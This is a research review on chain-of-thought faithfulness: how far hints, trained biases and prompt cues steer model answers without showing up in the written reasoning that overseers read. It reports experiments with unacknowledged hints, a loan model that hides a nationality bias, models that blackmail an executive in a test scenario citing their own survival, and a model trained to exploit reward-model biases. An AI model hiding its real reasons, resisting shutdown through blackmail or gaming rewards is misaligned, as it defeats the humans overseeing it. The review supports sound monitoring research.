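The direct and indirect effects were often of similar size. Gemma-3-4B had a significantly larger direct effect on OpenbookQA and ARC-Easy, while Llama-3-8B had a larger indirect effect on OpenbookQA and StrategyQA. The Llama result warrants some caution because the model often wrote no reasoning when the hint was in the prompt. In a related test, only 24 of its 175 OpenbookQA texts and 16 of its 150 StrategyQA texts were usable.

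The form of the hint made a clearer difference. The direct effect was generally larger with the metadata hint, and the indirect effect with the black squares. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that metadata gives the answer away, so the model doesn't need to work toward it, whereas a pattern of squares is subtle enough to act through the reasoning. The hints also differed in strength. On ARC-Easy, the metadata hint changed 2,282 of Gemma-3-4B's 2,376 answers, and the black squares changed 69. For that model, the stronger hint was also the one that mostly bypassed the written reasoning, which is worse for an overseer than if the weaker hint had done so.

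They also measured the combined probability of the options that the hint did not favor. Here the indirect effect exceeded the direct effect more often, and some direct effects were indistinguishable from zero. They conclude that unacknowledged hints work partly by leading the model to write text that suppresses the alternatives. That may be right, but probability moving to or from tokens that are not answer options could account for part of the pattern. Some probability must have moved this way, because otherwise any gain for the hinted option would exactly equal the loss for the rest, and the two analyses would show equal and opposite effects.

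Results for two larger models were less uniform. Llama-3.3-70B had a nonzero indirect effect under the professor hint on both datasets tested, as did Qwen-3-32B, a reasoning model, on StrategyQA. But under the metadata hint, Qwen-3-32B had a *negative* indirect effect on both datasets. When the experimenters moved the reasoning it wrote with the hint into the plain prompt, the hinted answer was less likely than with the model's ordinary reasoning. The direct path still made the hinted answer more likely, and a bypass share can exceed 100% when the two effects oppose each other in this way. The negative effect is probably small in absolute terms, because the experimenters always hinted at an answer the model had not chosen, and the probability of such an answer has little room to fall.

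The weakest part of the study is the automated judge that decided whether a transcript acknowledged the hint. On 100 transcripts that the researchers also labeled by hand, it had a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%. These figures imply that the researchers found about 16 acknowledgments, of which the judge caught five, and that it wrongly flagged nine other transcripts. The missed acknowledgments matter most because they put transcripts that mentioned the hint among those counted as silent. To check, Zaman and Srivastava repeated two other tests, one that replaces the reasoning with dots and one that makes the model unlearn individual steps, using only transcripts with no hint-related words, and the results barely changed.

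That check did not cover the swap, but the swap seems to have used a similar word filter. The researchers left out Qwen-3-32B on OpenbookQA under the professor hint because all of its texts contained hint-related words, although the judge had classed 55 of 84 as not acknowledging the hint. The finding that text can carry a hint's influence without mentioning the hint is therefore more secure than the judge's accuracy would suggest.

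### Freezing the reasoning of a biased loan officer

Hints come from the experimenter, but a model can also acquire a bias in training. *Do models say what they learn*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an experiment that trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to approve loans for Canadians and reject them for Americans. The training used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the outputs the trainer wants. By the end, the model followed the nationality rule in about 99.5% of 2,000 new cases. It named the applicant's nationality in 43.9% of responses, usually while summarizing the application, but never gave nationality as a reason.

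The bias nevertheless shaped the reasoning. Two applications were identical except for nationality, and in both the applicant's expenses exceeded income by $1,090 a year. The model wrote that the Canadian's deficit was "not significant enough to be a major concern" but called the American's risk of default relatively high.

The author then took 1,200 responses whose reasoning did not mention nationality, switched the nationality in the prompt, kept the reasoning fixed and had the model recommend again. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same. The 15% that changed is roughly the bypass share, because nationality had decided nearly every recommendation before the swap and the total effect was therefore close to 100 percentage points. More exactly, the share that changes is 1 − NIE/TE when reasoning from the Canadian prompt is placed after the American prompt, and NDE/TE when reasoning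 from the American prompt is placed after the Canadian one. If the sample contained similar numbers of each, 15% is about the average of the two.

One commenter accepted that the text carried the bias but doubted that this would last. The commenter argued that the model settles on a recommendation as soon as it reads the nationality, then uses its reasoning to store that decision because the text is easier to use than one word far back in the prompt. The commenter expected the model to learn to use the word directly if training ran longer or if the reasoning sometimes misled it. The author agreed with the comparison to a store and replied that the experiment was about what models learn in this particular setting. Nobody in the discussion tested the prediction, but it is a good reason not to assume that a bypass share measured at one stage of training holds at the next.

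### When the text already states the answer

Other commenters raised a more basic problem, which was that the frozen reasoning usually ended with a judgment, such as that the applicant was "likely to repay the loan on time". A model that has just written those words will almost always approve the loan, whatever nationality the prompt mentions, so a direct effect near zero is almost guaranteed. One commenter had run a similar toy experiment and found a direct effect of zero whenever the whole text stayed frozen.

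The objection does not make the 85% wrong, because the recommendation did follow the text. But the text includes a verdict that the model wrote with the prompt still in its context. For example, the reasoning might recite an applicant's finances without taking a side and then end with "likely to repay", which the model wrote only because the applicant is Canadian. Swapping the complete text would show no bypass, yet an overseer would see a verdict with no reason for it, because the applicant's nationality influenced only the last line.

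An experimenter could expose this by cutting the text just before the verdict, switching the nationality while keeping the written argument fixed, and letting the model write the conclusion. If the argument was unbiased, nationality would decide almost every verdict, and nearly all of its influence would count as bypassing the argument. If the bias had already entered the argument, through remarks about worrying deficits and approaching retirement, many verdicts would stay the same after the switch.

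Two follow-ups by the post's author come close to this test. In one, the model's earlier reasoning was frozen, including the verdict, but the model could add to it before making a recommendation. The share of unchanged recommendations fell from 85% to 75%. One American-style rejection became an approval after the model added that the applicant's income was "relatively high". In the other, the author deleted the second half of each text, about 150 tokens, and let the model write a new one. Only about 37% of recommendations stayed the same.

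With no frozen text, that figure would be around 1%, since the switched nationality would decide nearly everything. The first half of the reasoning therefore already carried a good part of the bias, usually well before any verdict, which counts against the strongest version of the objection. Much of the influence behind the other 63% probably passed through the new second half, which an overseer would also read, so the 63% shouldn't be taken as the share that bypassed the written reasoning. Cutting right before the verdict would separate the argument from the conclusion much better than cutting halfway through.

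It isn't always obvious where to make that cut, because reasoning models often propose an answer early, question it and return to it several times. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) gave one model growing portions of another model's reasoning and made it answer at each stage. On AIME, a mathematics competition, 94.5% of the first correct answers came at or after the point where the text stated the answer. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles, 40.1% came before the complete solution appeared, because the text revealed it piece by piece. Swapping whole texts on AIME problems would therefore largely test copying. On the puzzles, there is no single sentence to remove, so the experimenter would have to try several cuts and report the direct effect at each.

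### Following a hint sentence by sentence

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with and without a note that a professor favored a wrong answer. They kept 40 questions on which the note raised the probability of that answer by more than ten percentage points. For each question, they chose a transcript in which the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the note. They pasted the first sentence of that reasoning after the prompt without the note, let the model continue 100 times and counted the hinted answers. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three and so on to the end.

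Each point on the resulting curve is the hint's indirect effect through part of the text. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, an earlier post on the same experiment, illustrates this with made-up numbers. If the model gives the hinted answer in 10% of ordinary runs and in 30% of runs that start with eight sentences of hinted reasoning, those eight sentences account for 20 percentage points of the hint's effect.

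The curves usually rose gradually, without a jump at any one sentence. This bears on the stated-conclusion objection, because the curve would stay flat until the end if the hint's influence entered only when the model stated its conclusion. Macar and colleagues call this gradual influence "nudged reasoning". At each step, the hint slightly shifts which fact the model recalls, how it phrases that fact and whether it backtracks. With a hint in the prompt, the model wrote "Wait", its usual sign of backtracking, 30% less often.

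The experiment probably exaggerates the rise because it used only transcripts that ended at the hinted answer. Suppose the hint points to B, which the model also chooses in 10% of runs without a hint. Adding more of a transcript from one of those runs to the prompt would also push the model toward B, so part of the rise would have appeared even without a hint. Comparing a random sample of transcripts from runs with the hint to a random sample from runs without it would isolate the hint's contribution. The earlier post does offer some separate evidence, since the sentences that most increased the probability of the hinted answer also tended to be ones that the hint had made more likely.

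*Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) has a similar difficulty. It compares pairs of prompts that differ in one protected attribute, such as a person's sex, and tracks the gap between the two answers as the reasoning proceeds. The gap grows toward its maximum once biased reasoning appears in pairs whose final answers differ, and stays near zero or shrinks in pairs whose final answers agree. Sorting the pairs by their final answers determines whether the gap ends up large or small, so only the timing of its growth is informative.

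Macar and colleagues also estimated how much influence passes through the written reasoning in a study of hiring. Qwen3-8B judged résumés that were identical except for the candidate's name. On average across eight résumés, the kinds of sentences in the reasoning accounted for 77.5% of the difference between Black women and white men, although the effect was statistically significant for only five of the eight. This figure comes from a regression on finished transcripts, not from a swap, so it has the weaknesses of adjusting for a mediator. The researchers note that a sentence such as "Therefore, the answer is no" predicts the decision almost perfectly but contributes very little to it. If the predictors included such sentences, 77.5% is too high an estimate of how much of the difference passed through the argument.

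A hint can also make the written reasoning matter less to an answer, even when the hint doesn't change that answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) counts the steps in a model's reasoning that make a difference to its answer. Adding a cue to the prompt sharply reduced that number, though the reasoning stayed about as long. The drop appeared both in the 58 of 100 examples where the model switched to the suggested answer and in the 37 where it had agreed with that answer from the start. In the five where the model resisted the cue, the number of influential steps hardly changed, but five cases are too few to support a conclusion. Swap studies that keep only changed answers would miss the 37 examples where the cue had no total effect on the answer but apparently made the text less important to it.

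In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) gave two models accounts of personal disputes, with or without a suggestion that the narrator was in the wrong. The suggestion lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% for Gemma-4-E4B and from 72.3% to 62.5% for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. In 500 responses from each model, they found at least 4 open acknowledgments of the suggestion by Gemma and 113 by DeepSeek. They then ran the most detailed recent swap, holding a complete response fixed, adding or removing the suggestion, and comparing next-token probabilities at every position.

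The suggestion changed the wording throughout. In one case, Im and colleagues replaced some of Gemma's activations with those from a run without the suggestion, and the model became more likely to write that the storyteller felt "guilt" at an apology and less likely to write "suspicious". A substantial part of the influence passed through activations at the words of the question and at spaces, line breaks and punctuation, where a reader of the text would see no sign of it.

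Each of these shifts is a direct effect on one word, since everything before it stays fixed. But once the model writes "suspicious", the word influences every later sentence, including the verdict. The gradual indirect effect in *Thought Branches* could well be the sum of many such small direct effects. The share of a hint's influence that counts as passing through the reasoning therefore depends on how much of the reasoning the experimenter holds fixed.

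## What happens to the answer when the reasoning is edited, deleted or overwritten?

Many experiments keep the prompt fixed and change the model's written reasoning. The experimenter cuts the reasoning short, adds a mistake, replaces it with dots or inserts a new thought, then checks whether the answer changes. These tests measure how much the answer depends on the written reasoning, which is only part of what determines how much of the model's behavior bypasses the channels overseers watch.

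### One arrow out of three

Of the causal graph's three arrows, an edit to the reasoning tests only the one that runs from the reasoning to the answer. The natural indirect effect also depends on how much the hint changes the reasoning:

NIE = Σₘ [P(m | X = 1) − P(m | X = 0)] × E[Y(0, m)]

The part in brackets is how much adding the hint changes the probability that the model writes text m. The last term is the probability of the hinted answer given text m. Editing the text measures how the last term varies with m, but not the part in brackets or the hint's direct effect.

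A model's answers can depend heavily on its written reasoning even when a hint's influence bypasses that reasoning completely. Suppose deleting the reasoning changes 60% of a model's answers, and a professor's note raises the probability of a wrong option by 0.30 without altering the reasoning. All of the note's influence then bypasses the text. Conversely, deleting the reasoning might change only 5% of another model's answers, but a weak hint with an effect of 0.04 could act entirely through the text, so its bypass share would be zero.

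If the answer depends very little on the reasoning, that limits how large an effect a hint can have through the reasoning. Suppose no text the model might write could move the probability of the hinted answer by more than 0.05. The indirect effect then can't exceed 0.05, so for a hint with a total effect of 0.50, at least 90% would bypass the reasoning, counting any interaction as bypass. But this holds only if the experimenter has tried the kinds of text the model would actually write, and most edits produce other kinds.

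### Truncation, mistakes, filler and paraphrase

The standard tests come from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The researchers tested a 175-billion-parameter assistant that predates today's reasoning models and usually wrote about four sentences before answering a multiple-choice question. Their results are now of historical interest, but later work still uses their methods.

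The truncation test cut the reasoning after each sentence in turn and made the model answer from what remained. In the test with inserted mistakes, another model rewrote one sentence to include an error, and the original model continued from there. One question said that 30% of a population owned a television and that 24% of those owners had at least four. When the altered sentence gave 20% instead of 24%, the model calculated 6% instead of 7.2% and chose a wrong option.

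The table gives results for five of the eight tasks. The scores are averages over all the places where the experimenters cut or altered the text. A score of 0 means that the answer never changed, and 1 means that it always did.

| Task | Truncation | Inserted mistake | Accuracy gained from reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 15.3 |
| Logic questions (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 1.0 |
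| Broad exam questions (MMLU) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 3.8 |
| Text completion (HellaSwag) | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.7 |
| Easy science questions (ARC) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.8 |

How much the answer depended on the reasoning varied greatly by task and had little to do with whether the reasoning helped. On the logic questions, the reasoning often changed the answer but barely improved accuracy.

The filler test replaced the reasoning with strings of dots to check whether the computation allowed by extra tokens was enough to improve the model's answers. Accuracy did not rise on any task for this model. This result doesn't rule out hidden computation at the tokens of real reasoning, which give the model more information to process than dots do.

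In the paraphrase test, a model that could not see the question reworded the beginning of the reasoning, and the original model continued from the new wording. Accuracy stayed about the same on almost all tasks, which is evidence that the improvement does not come from a code hidden in the phrasing. But a hint could still act through phrasing without affecting average accuracy, and Im and colleagues found that a suggestion in the prompt shifted word choices throughout a response. Researchers could reword hinted reasoning before swapping it into the plain prompt to measure how much of the hint's indirect effect remains.

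Lanham and colleagues also found that, on seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than it changed the 175-billion-parameter model's. They suspected that a larger model can often predict the answer confidently without the text. If so, the tests can miss a model's use of its reasoning, because a model may still use reasoning it doesn't need.

### When the answer has two sources

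Suppose a model adds 264 and 964. It writes out the steps, reaches 1228 and copies that number into its answer. It can also do the sum internally when there is no text to copy from. Imagine that an experimenter could block the internal calculation and found these probabilities of a correct answer:

| | Internal calculation available | Internal calculation blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in place | 0.99 | 0.97 |
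| Reasoning deleted | 0.96 | 0.02 |

Deleting the reasoning lowers accuracy by only three percentage points, because the model can then use its internal calculation instead. The experimenter might conclude that the text had no effect on the answer, even though the model had copied its answer from the text when it was there. The experimenter could detect the copying by writing a wrong number, such as 1238, into the reasoning. If the model then answered 1238 in 90% of runs, the text would clearly be controlling the answer.

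Lanham and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since inserting mistakes changed more answers than truncating the reasoning did on all eight tasks. Redundancy could explain the difference, but resampling may also contribute, because the model wrote new reasoning after each mistake, and sampling new reasoning changes some answers even without an inserted mistake.

A hint can have redundant paths too. Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.10 with neither the hint nor the hinted reasoning, and 0.80 with either one or both. Removing the hint's path through the text makes no difference, so NDE/TE is 100%. But the hinted reasoning alone produces the whole effect, so 1 − NIE/TE is 0%. An NDE/TE far above 1 − NIE/TE is a sign of redundancy. Networks can also compensate internally when an experimenter disables one of their parts, which similarly complicates tests of internal features.

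### Scoring each step

Redundancy can also occur within the text, as when a model works out a result and then checks it. Corrupting only the check doesn't change the answer, because the original working still gives it. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) devised the True-Thinking Score to deal with this problem in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* In a post on an earlier version of the work, they distinguish steps that are needed together with earlier ones (an "and" relationship) from steps that could each supply the answer separately (an "or" relationship).

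To score a step, the experimenter makes small random changes to its numbers and asks for an answer immediately afterward. The necessity test measures how much this lowers the model's confidence in its original final answer when the earlier steps are intact. The sufficiency test makes the same comparison after the experimenter has also altered the numbers in the earlier steps. The score is the average size of the two effects:

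TTS = ½ × (|necessity effect| + |sufficiency effect|)

Suppose altering a checking step lowers confidence from 0.98 to 0.96 when the earlier work is intact, and from 0.70 to 0.10 when it is not. The effects are 0.02 and 0.60, and the score is their average, 0.31. The necessity test alone would have missed the step's influence because it measures only the first effect.

Zhao and colleagues call steps with scores of 0.005 or less "decorative". On MATH, a set of competition problems, decorative steps made up nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% of those by the 1.1-trillion-parameter Kimi-K2.6, and nearly 30% of those by Nemotron3-Super-120B. When a smaller model worked on AIME problems, only 6.4% of its steps scored above 0.3.

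These percentages probably overstate how much of the reasoning has no effect on the answer, because the experimenter asks for the answer right after the step. An early step may supply a number the model needs twenty steps later. If the model can't yet reach the answer with either the correct number or the altered one, both effects are close to zero and the step appears not to matter. Later steps did score higher on average. The score also can't show whether the model internally duplicates a calculation it writes out, since the experimenter alters only the text.

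Zhao and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's reasoning and found that accuracy on MATH held up fairly well. But the remaining steps could contain results that the model had derived from the deleted ones. For example, deleting the working behind "1164 + 64 = 1228" leaves the answer in place. A training experiment gives better evidence that some steps were dispensable. After training on 300 pruned examples, a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model used 488 tokens on MATH instead of 732, and its accuracy stayed at 88%.

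Another difficulty with deleting a step and letting the model continue is that the model may write the same idea again a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues ran into this in a test where an AI assistant reads company emails and learns that an executive plans to wipe it and is having an affair. They took transcripts in which four models blackmailed the executive, removed one sentence at a time and had the model continue from that point. When an idea came back, they removed it again until it stopped reappearing.

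Sentences about self-preservation usually disappeared within about four rounds of deletion, and losing them hardly affected the outcome. Permanently removing sentences that formed a plan had a larger effect, a difference that single deletions had not revealed. The planning result is partly circular, since a run that never plans a threat is unlikely to end in one. The self-preservation result is more informative, because a monitor could flag "My survival takes precedence" as the motive for the blackmail even though removing that sentence would have changed the outcome very little.

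### Removing knowledge from the weights

Deleting a step from the written reasoning doesn't remove the underlying knowledge from the model, so Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) changed the model itself in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*. They trained it to assign a lower probability to a particular reasoning step, while penalizing other changes in its behavior, and then had it answer the question with no written reasoning. If the answer changed, they counted the reasoning as faithful.

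They tested four models with between 3 and 8 billion parameters on four sets of multiple-choice questions, and compared unlearning with inserted mistakes:

| Model and questions | Answers changed by unlearning a step | Answers changed by an inserted mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, harder science (ARC-Challenge) | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, harder science (ARC-Challenge) | 64.4% | 31.1% |
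| Mistral-7B, science facts (OpenbookQA) | 60.0% | 35.7% |
| Phi-3-mini, multi-step yes-or-no (StrategyQA) | 22.2% | 49.7% |

The unlearning was fairly precise. On unrelated questions from the same sets, the altered models gave the same answers as before about 95% of the time or more, and their scores on a general exam barely changed.

Unlike the other tests, this one has the model answer without written reasoning, so it measures whether the text describes knowledge that the model uses when it answers directly. A model could score highly here and still ignore its text. For Llama-3-8B, unlearning changed more than twice as many answers as a mistake in the text did. One would expect this if the reasoning often described the model's knowledge correctly but the answer did not depend on the written copy, which would still count as bypass.

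The method works only for questions that the model answers the same way with and without reasoning, so it leaves out cases where the reasoning changed the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* notes the same restriction when it reuses the method. Tutek and colleagues treat their rates as lower bounds, since the unlearning may have failed or the model may have had another valid line of reasoning. But removing a fact that the question depends on tends to change the answer whether or not the model used that step, which raises the rates.

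### Editing a rubric before the grade

When free-form reasoning is edited, it is often unclear what the new answer should be. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by having models fill in structures that fully determine the answer. In a chemistry grading task, the model marked each rubric item true or false and then gave a total score. The experimenters changed some of the entries, which changed the correct total, and checked whether the model's score changed to match.

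Across twelve models, answers usually agreed with the structure more often before an edit than after it. On three of the four benchmarks, the share of cases in which the answer agreed both before and after the edit was on average 18 to 23 percentage points lower than the share in which it agreed before. On the chemistry rubrics, Llama-3.1-70B fell only from 70% to 64%. Qwen3-235B had the largest drop, on a task that asked models to trace a short program line by line and predict its output. Its prediction agreed with its own trace in 74% of cases before the edit, but in only 16% both before and after.

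A model that fails to follow an edited structure may have worked out the answer from the original prompt, which is bypass, or it may have tried to use the structure and made a mistake. To separate the two, Somov and colleagues gave eight models a tool that did the final calculation, so the models only had to pass it the structure. The gap fell below three percentage points in most cases. They conclude that much of the gap came from difficulty with the calculation, but that the larger Qwen models had been bypassing the trace on the programming task and working directly from the code.

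That seems right for the programming task, where Qwen3-235B was good at following its own traces. It is also a sensible way to treat a trace that contradicts the code. The tool result is less decisive for the other tasks because the tool changes the system as well as the measurement. Once software computes the decision from the structure, the prompt can affect the decision only through what the model passes to the tool. Developers could use this setup when they want the record overseers read to determine the outcome.

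Other remedies helped less. Telling the model that someone might have edited the structure, and that it should trust the edited version, gave inconsistent results. Training Qwen-3-8B to prefer answers that followed the edits raised its before-and-after consistency from 52% to 73% on the chemistry rubrics. On a fact-checking task, the same kind of training raised accuracy from 63% to 92% but left that consistency at about 30%, so the model was no easier to correct through its checklist.

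Most models followed edits that introduced errors more readily than edits that corrected them. This would be worrying for a teacher or doctor who relies on correcting a checklist. But the comparison between the two kinds of edit isn't entirely fair, because the corrections came from cases where the model had filled in the structure wrongly, and those were probably harder to begin with.

### Writing a thought into the reasoning

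An experimenter can also add text to a model's reasoning. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used 50 requests for which the models almost always included a particular item, such as Einstein in a list of the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They then inserted a thought into the reasoning section telling the model to leave that item out. For Einstein, the reason given in the "plausible" version was that pseudoscientific groups had co-opted his name, while the reason in the "extreme" version was that he was human and the model hated humans.

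Three models produced 45,000 responses in all. The table shows how often the expected item still appeared:

| Model | No added thought | Plausible thought | Extreme thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 43.6% | 26.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 7.1% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 13.9% | 7.8% |

Text in the reasoning section can clearly control an answer. When Hao and colleagues put one such instruction in the user's prompt, the model attributed it to the user, but when they put it in the reasoning section, the model treated it as its own decision.

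However, the experiment cannot measure bypass, because the cause it studies starts out inside the reasoning section. In ordinary use, an influence from the prompt or from training may or may not produce a thought like this. If it acted on the answer directly, the reasoning section's control over the answer would not help an overseer.

Hao and colleagues then asked the models why the item was missing. Depending on the model, they acknowledged the real reason in an average of 1.0% to 17.9% of responses after an extreme thought, and 14.2% to 70.9% after a plausible one. Otherwise they gave unrelated reasons, such as wanting to cover a variety of fields. Someone who relied on these later explanations would usually have missed the instruction, which was stated plainly in the original reasoning.

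### Text the model would not have written

These tests often give the model text unlike what it would write, such as strings of dots, reasoning that stops halfway or sums with randomly altered numbers. Reasoning in which the model hates Einstein for being human is an extreme case. The model's response to such text may be a poor guide to how it uses its own. A test might understate the text's importance if the model notices that a sentence doesn't belong and ignores it, or overstate it if the model reacts strongly to a blunt instruction of a kind that never occurs in practice.

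Macar and colleagues compared natural and unnatural edits in the blackmail scenario and in one where the model could expose wrongdoing. They inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concern or other thoughts that might discourage the behavior. The unnatural sentences were written by hand, by another model, or by the same model in a different run. To get natural ones, they had the model generate many possible next sentences at the insertion point and picked those with the intended meaning.

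The foreign sentences had almost no effect on the final outcome. Natural ones had much larger effects, and some kinds eliminated the blackmail. In the blackmail scenario, about a quarter of the foreign sentences had no visible effect even on the surrounding text, compared with 11% of the natural ones. Part of the difference may come from content, since a sentence generated on the spot, unlike a stock sentence about ethics, can refer to the exact plan under consideration.

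Inserted text sometimes has a larger effect. Repeatedly adding stock steering sentences at random points in a model's reasoning changed its behavior more than regenerating passages that contained unwanted phrases. But that kind of regeneration only removes a phrase, and the model can express the same intention in other words. Macar and colleagues selected natural sentences that expressed a new meaning, which is a stronger intervention than removing a phrase.

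Swapped reasoning has the same problem to a lesser degree, because the model wrote it for a slightly different prompt. An experimenter can at least check the probability the model assigns to the swapped text under its new prompt and report very unlikely cases separately.

### Patching the activations behind the text

Another approach, activation patching, leaves the words of the reasoning in place but replaces the model's internal activations at those words with activations from another run. *Bypassing the Rationale* uses it to compute a CoT Mediation Index. The experimenters run one prompt that contains reasoning and one that does not. At one layer, they copy activations from the run without reasoning into the positions of the reasoning tokens in the other run, then measure how far the log-probability of a reference answer falls.

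Patching can disrupt a network wherever it is done, so the experimenters also patch an equal number of randomly chosen tokens outside the reasoning and average the result over several draws. If D is the drop from patching the reasoning and C is the drop from this control, then

CMI = max(0, D − C) / (D + C)

Any rise in log-probability counts as a drop of zero. The index is zero if the two drops add up to less than 0.0001, and a minimum denominator of 0.001 prevents tiny drops from producing large values. If D is 0.6 and C is 0.2, the index is 0.5.

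The paper defines bypass as 1 − CMI, which differs from the bypass share because the experiment has no hint whose effect could be divided between two paths. CMI instead compares the effect of patching the reasoning tokens (D) with the effect of patching other tokens (C). If both are 3.0, CMI is zero and "bypass" is 100%, even though patching the reasoning had a large effect. CMI also does not reflect the size of the effects, since drops of 0.006 and 0.002 give 0.5, just as drops of 0.6 and 0.2 do.

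The table shows the index, averaged over all layers, on 20 StrategyQA questions. It omits phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B because the paper reports identical figures for the two models in every column, which is probably a mistake.

| Model | Mean CMI | Layers with an effect, average per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-mini-MoE-instruct | 0.1230 | 27.03% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 0.0820 | 12.66% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0555 | 8.21% |
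| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 0.0452 | 5.14% |
| DialoGPT-large | 0.0137 | 1.94% |
| phi-1.5 | 0.0092 | 1.25% |
| phi-4 | 0.0065 | 0.75% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0014 | 0.14% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0000 | 0.00% |

The paper attributes the difference between Phi-4-mini-reasoning and the much larger phi-4 to training for reasoning. Size could explain it equally well, since Qwen3-1.7B also scores far higher than Qwen3-8B.

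The paper warns that a low value at one layer doesn't prove bypass. The network may process the reasoning in its early layers and move the useful information to other tokens. Patching the reasoning tokens in a later layer would then have no effect, even though the answer depended on the text. Zeros at every layer, as for Qwen3-4B, are harder to explain this way, but they could still arise if the control patch did as much damage as the reasoning patch.

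The prompts are a more serious weakness. The models didn't write the StrategyQA "reasoning", which consisted of facts, sub-questions and evidence supplied with the dataset. The prompts about common misconceptions contained no reasoning beyond the phrase "Let's think step by step", so the near-total bypass on those questions is meaningless. The math prompts did contain worked solutions. On 20 of those problems, DialoGPT-large's index ranged from zero (in five cases) to 0.87, which suggests that the answer's dependence on the reasoning varies a lot from problem to problem, at least in that older model.

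### Is the reasoning mainly latent?

*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) draws a broader conclusion from results like these. It argues that reasoning takes place mainly in sequences of internal states, and that the written text gives only a partial view of it. Wang compares this with two rival explanations, that the reasoning happens in the visible text and that it results from extra computation in whatever form.

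Several kinds of evidence support latent reasoning. Written reasoning often omits things that influenced the answer. Before a model finishes writing, researchers can sometimes predict from its activations whether its answer will be correct. They can also improve its reasoning without any written steps by changing a few internal features. Wang accepts that rival explanations fit some results better. For example, meaningless filler tokens can preserve much of the benefit of reasoning on some tasks, which favors the explanation that the benefit comes from extra computation.

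Wang's own experiments do not support a general claim either. Wang compared the best method of each type using equal compute. Methods that acted on internal states led by 1.9 percentage points on school math problems. Methods based on visible text led by 2.3 points on questions that required combining several documents, and extra computation led by 3.4 points on harder mathematics. No type clearly led on programming. Wang therefore presents latent reasoning as a default assumption for ordinary tasks, which is a much weaker claim than the paper's title.

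Other evidence counts against the strong version. Inserting a single sentence into the reasoning section removed Einstein from most lists, and inserting mistakes changed many answers to algebra problems. Korbak and colleagues' argument about memory also applies, because a standard Transformer has to pass a long enough series of dependent steps through the text.

Treating text and activations as competitors is also a problem, because a model can use its written words only by turning them into activations. Showing that activations matter therefore can't show that the text doesn't. In steering experiments, Zhao and colleagues found a direction in the activations that separated high-scoring steps from decorative ones, and added it at altered steps that a 7-billion-parameter model had been ignoring. On one set of competition problems, this made the model's correct answer wrong in 55% of cases,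 compared with 4% for a random direction. The written step was the same with or without steering, but the activations determined whether the model used it.

A fairer comparison damages the text while preserving the relevant activations, then does the reverse. When Wang tried this, preserving the activations was better by 4.9 points on the school math problems, while preserving the text was better by 1.9 points on the multi-document questions. The procedure for the multi-document questions included a written search plan, so the text had to affect the answer.

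## How much behavior passes through the internal features and probes that overseers read?

To miss less than they do by reading text alone, overseers could also use labeled features or probes to watch some of the activations behind the text. Most published figures on these tools measure how much of an activation the features can rebuild or how often a probe is right. Neither measures how much of the effect of something like the professor's note passes through the watched features.

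In 2020, Jesse Vig and colleagues were the first to apply mediation analysis to the components of a language model. They studied gender bias in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by comparing how likely it was to continue a prompt such as "The nurse said that" with "he" or "she". The cause was changing "nurse" to "man", and the mediator was a single neuron or attention head. They swapped the component's value between the two prompts, as later researchers swapped reasoning, to estimate the direct and indirect effects of the word change. A small fraction of the components accounted for most of the indirect effect.

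### How a sparse autoencoder splits an activation

Single neurons make poor labels because most of them respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features, chosen from a dictionary of thousands or millions:

x = b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + e

Here x is the activation, b is a constant, each d is the direction of one feature, and each a is how strongly that feature is active. Nearly all the a's are zero for any given token. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. The last term, e, is the error, the part of x that the features fail to rebuild. Later layers of the model use all of x, including e, so any effect e has on the model's behavior bypasses the features.

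Suppose the professor's note raises the log-odds of B by 2.0, all of it through the activations at one layer. An experimenter runs the prompt without the note, sets every feature to the strength it had with the note, and leaves the error term unchanged. If the log-odds rise by 1.5, a quarter of the effect bypasses the features. But overseers may watch only the feature for appeals to authority. If setting that feature alone raises the log-odds by 0.6, 70% of the effect bypasses what they watch.

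The dictionary can also lack the feature that matters. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) had AI agents investigate a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained to exploit the known biases of a reward model, a program that scores responses during training. One of Haiku's odd habits was putting chocolate in recipes. The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias, and access to the autoencoder did not reliably help the agents work out why Haiku behaved this way.

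### How large is the error term?

The usual measure is the share of the activations' variance that the features explain. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, lists published figures, including one of at least 65% for a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, which leaves up to 35% in the error term. These percentages don't measure shares of behavior, because a direction can have a large or small effect on the answer regardless of how much it varies.

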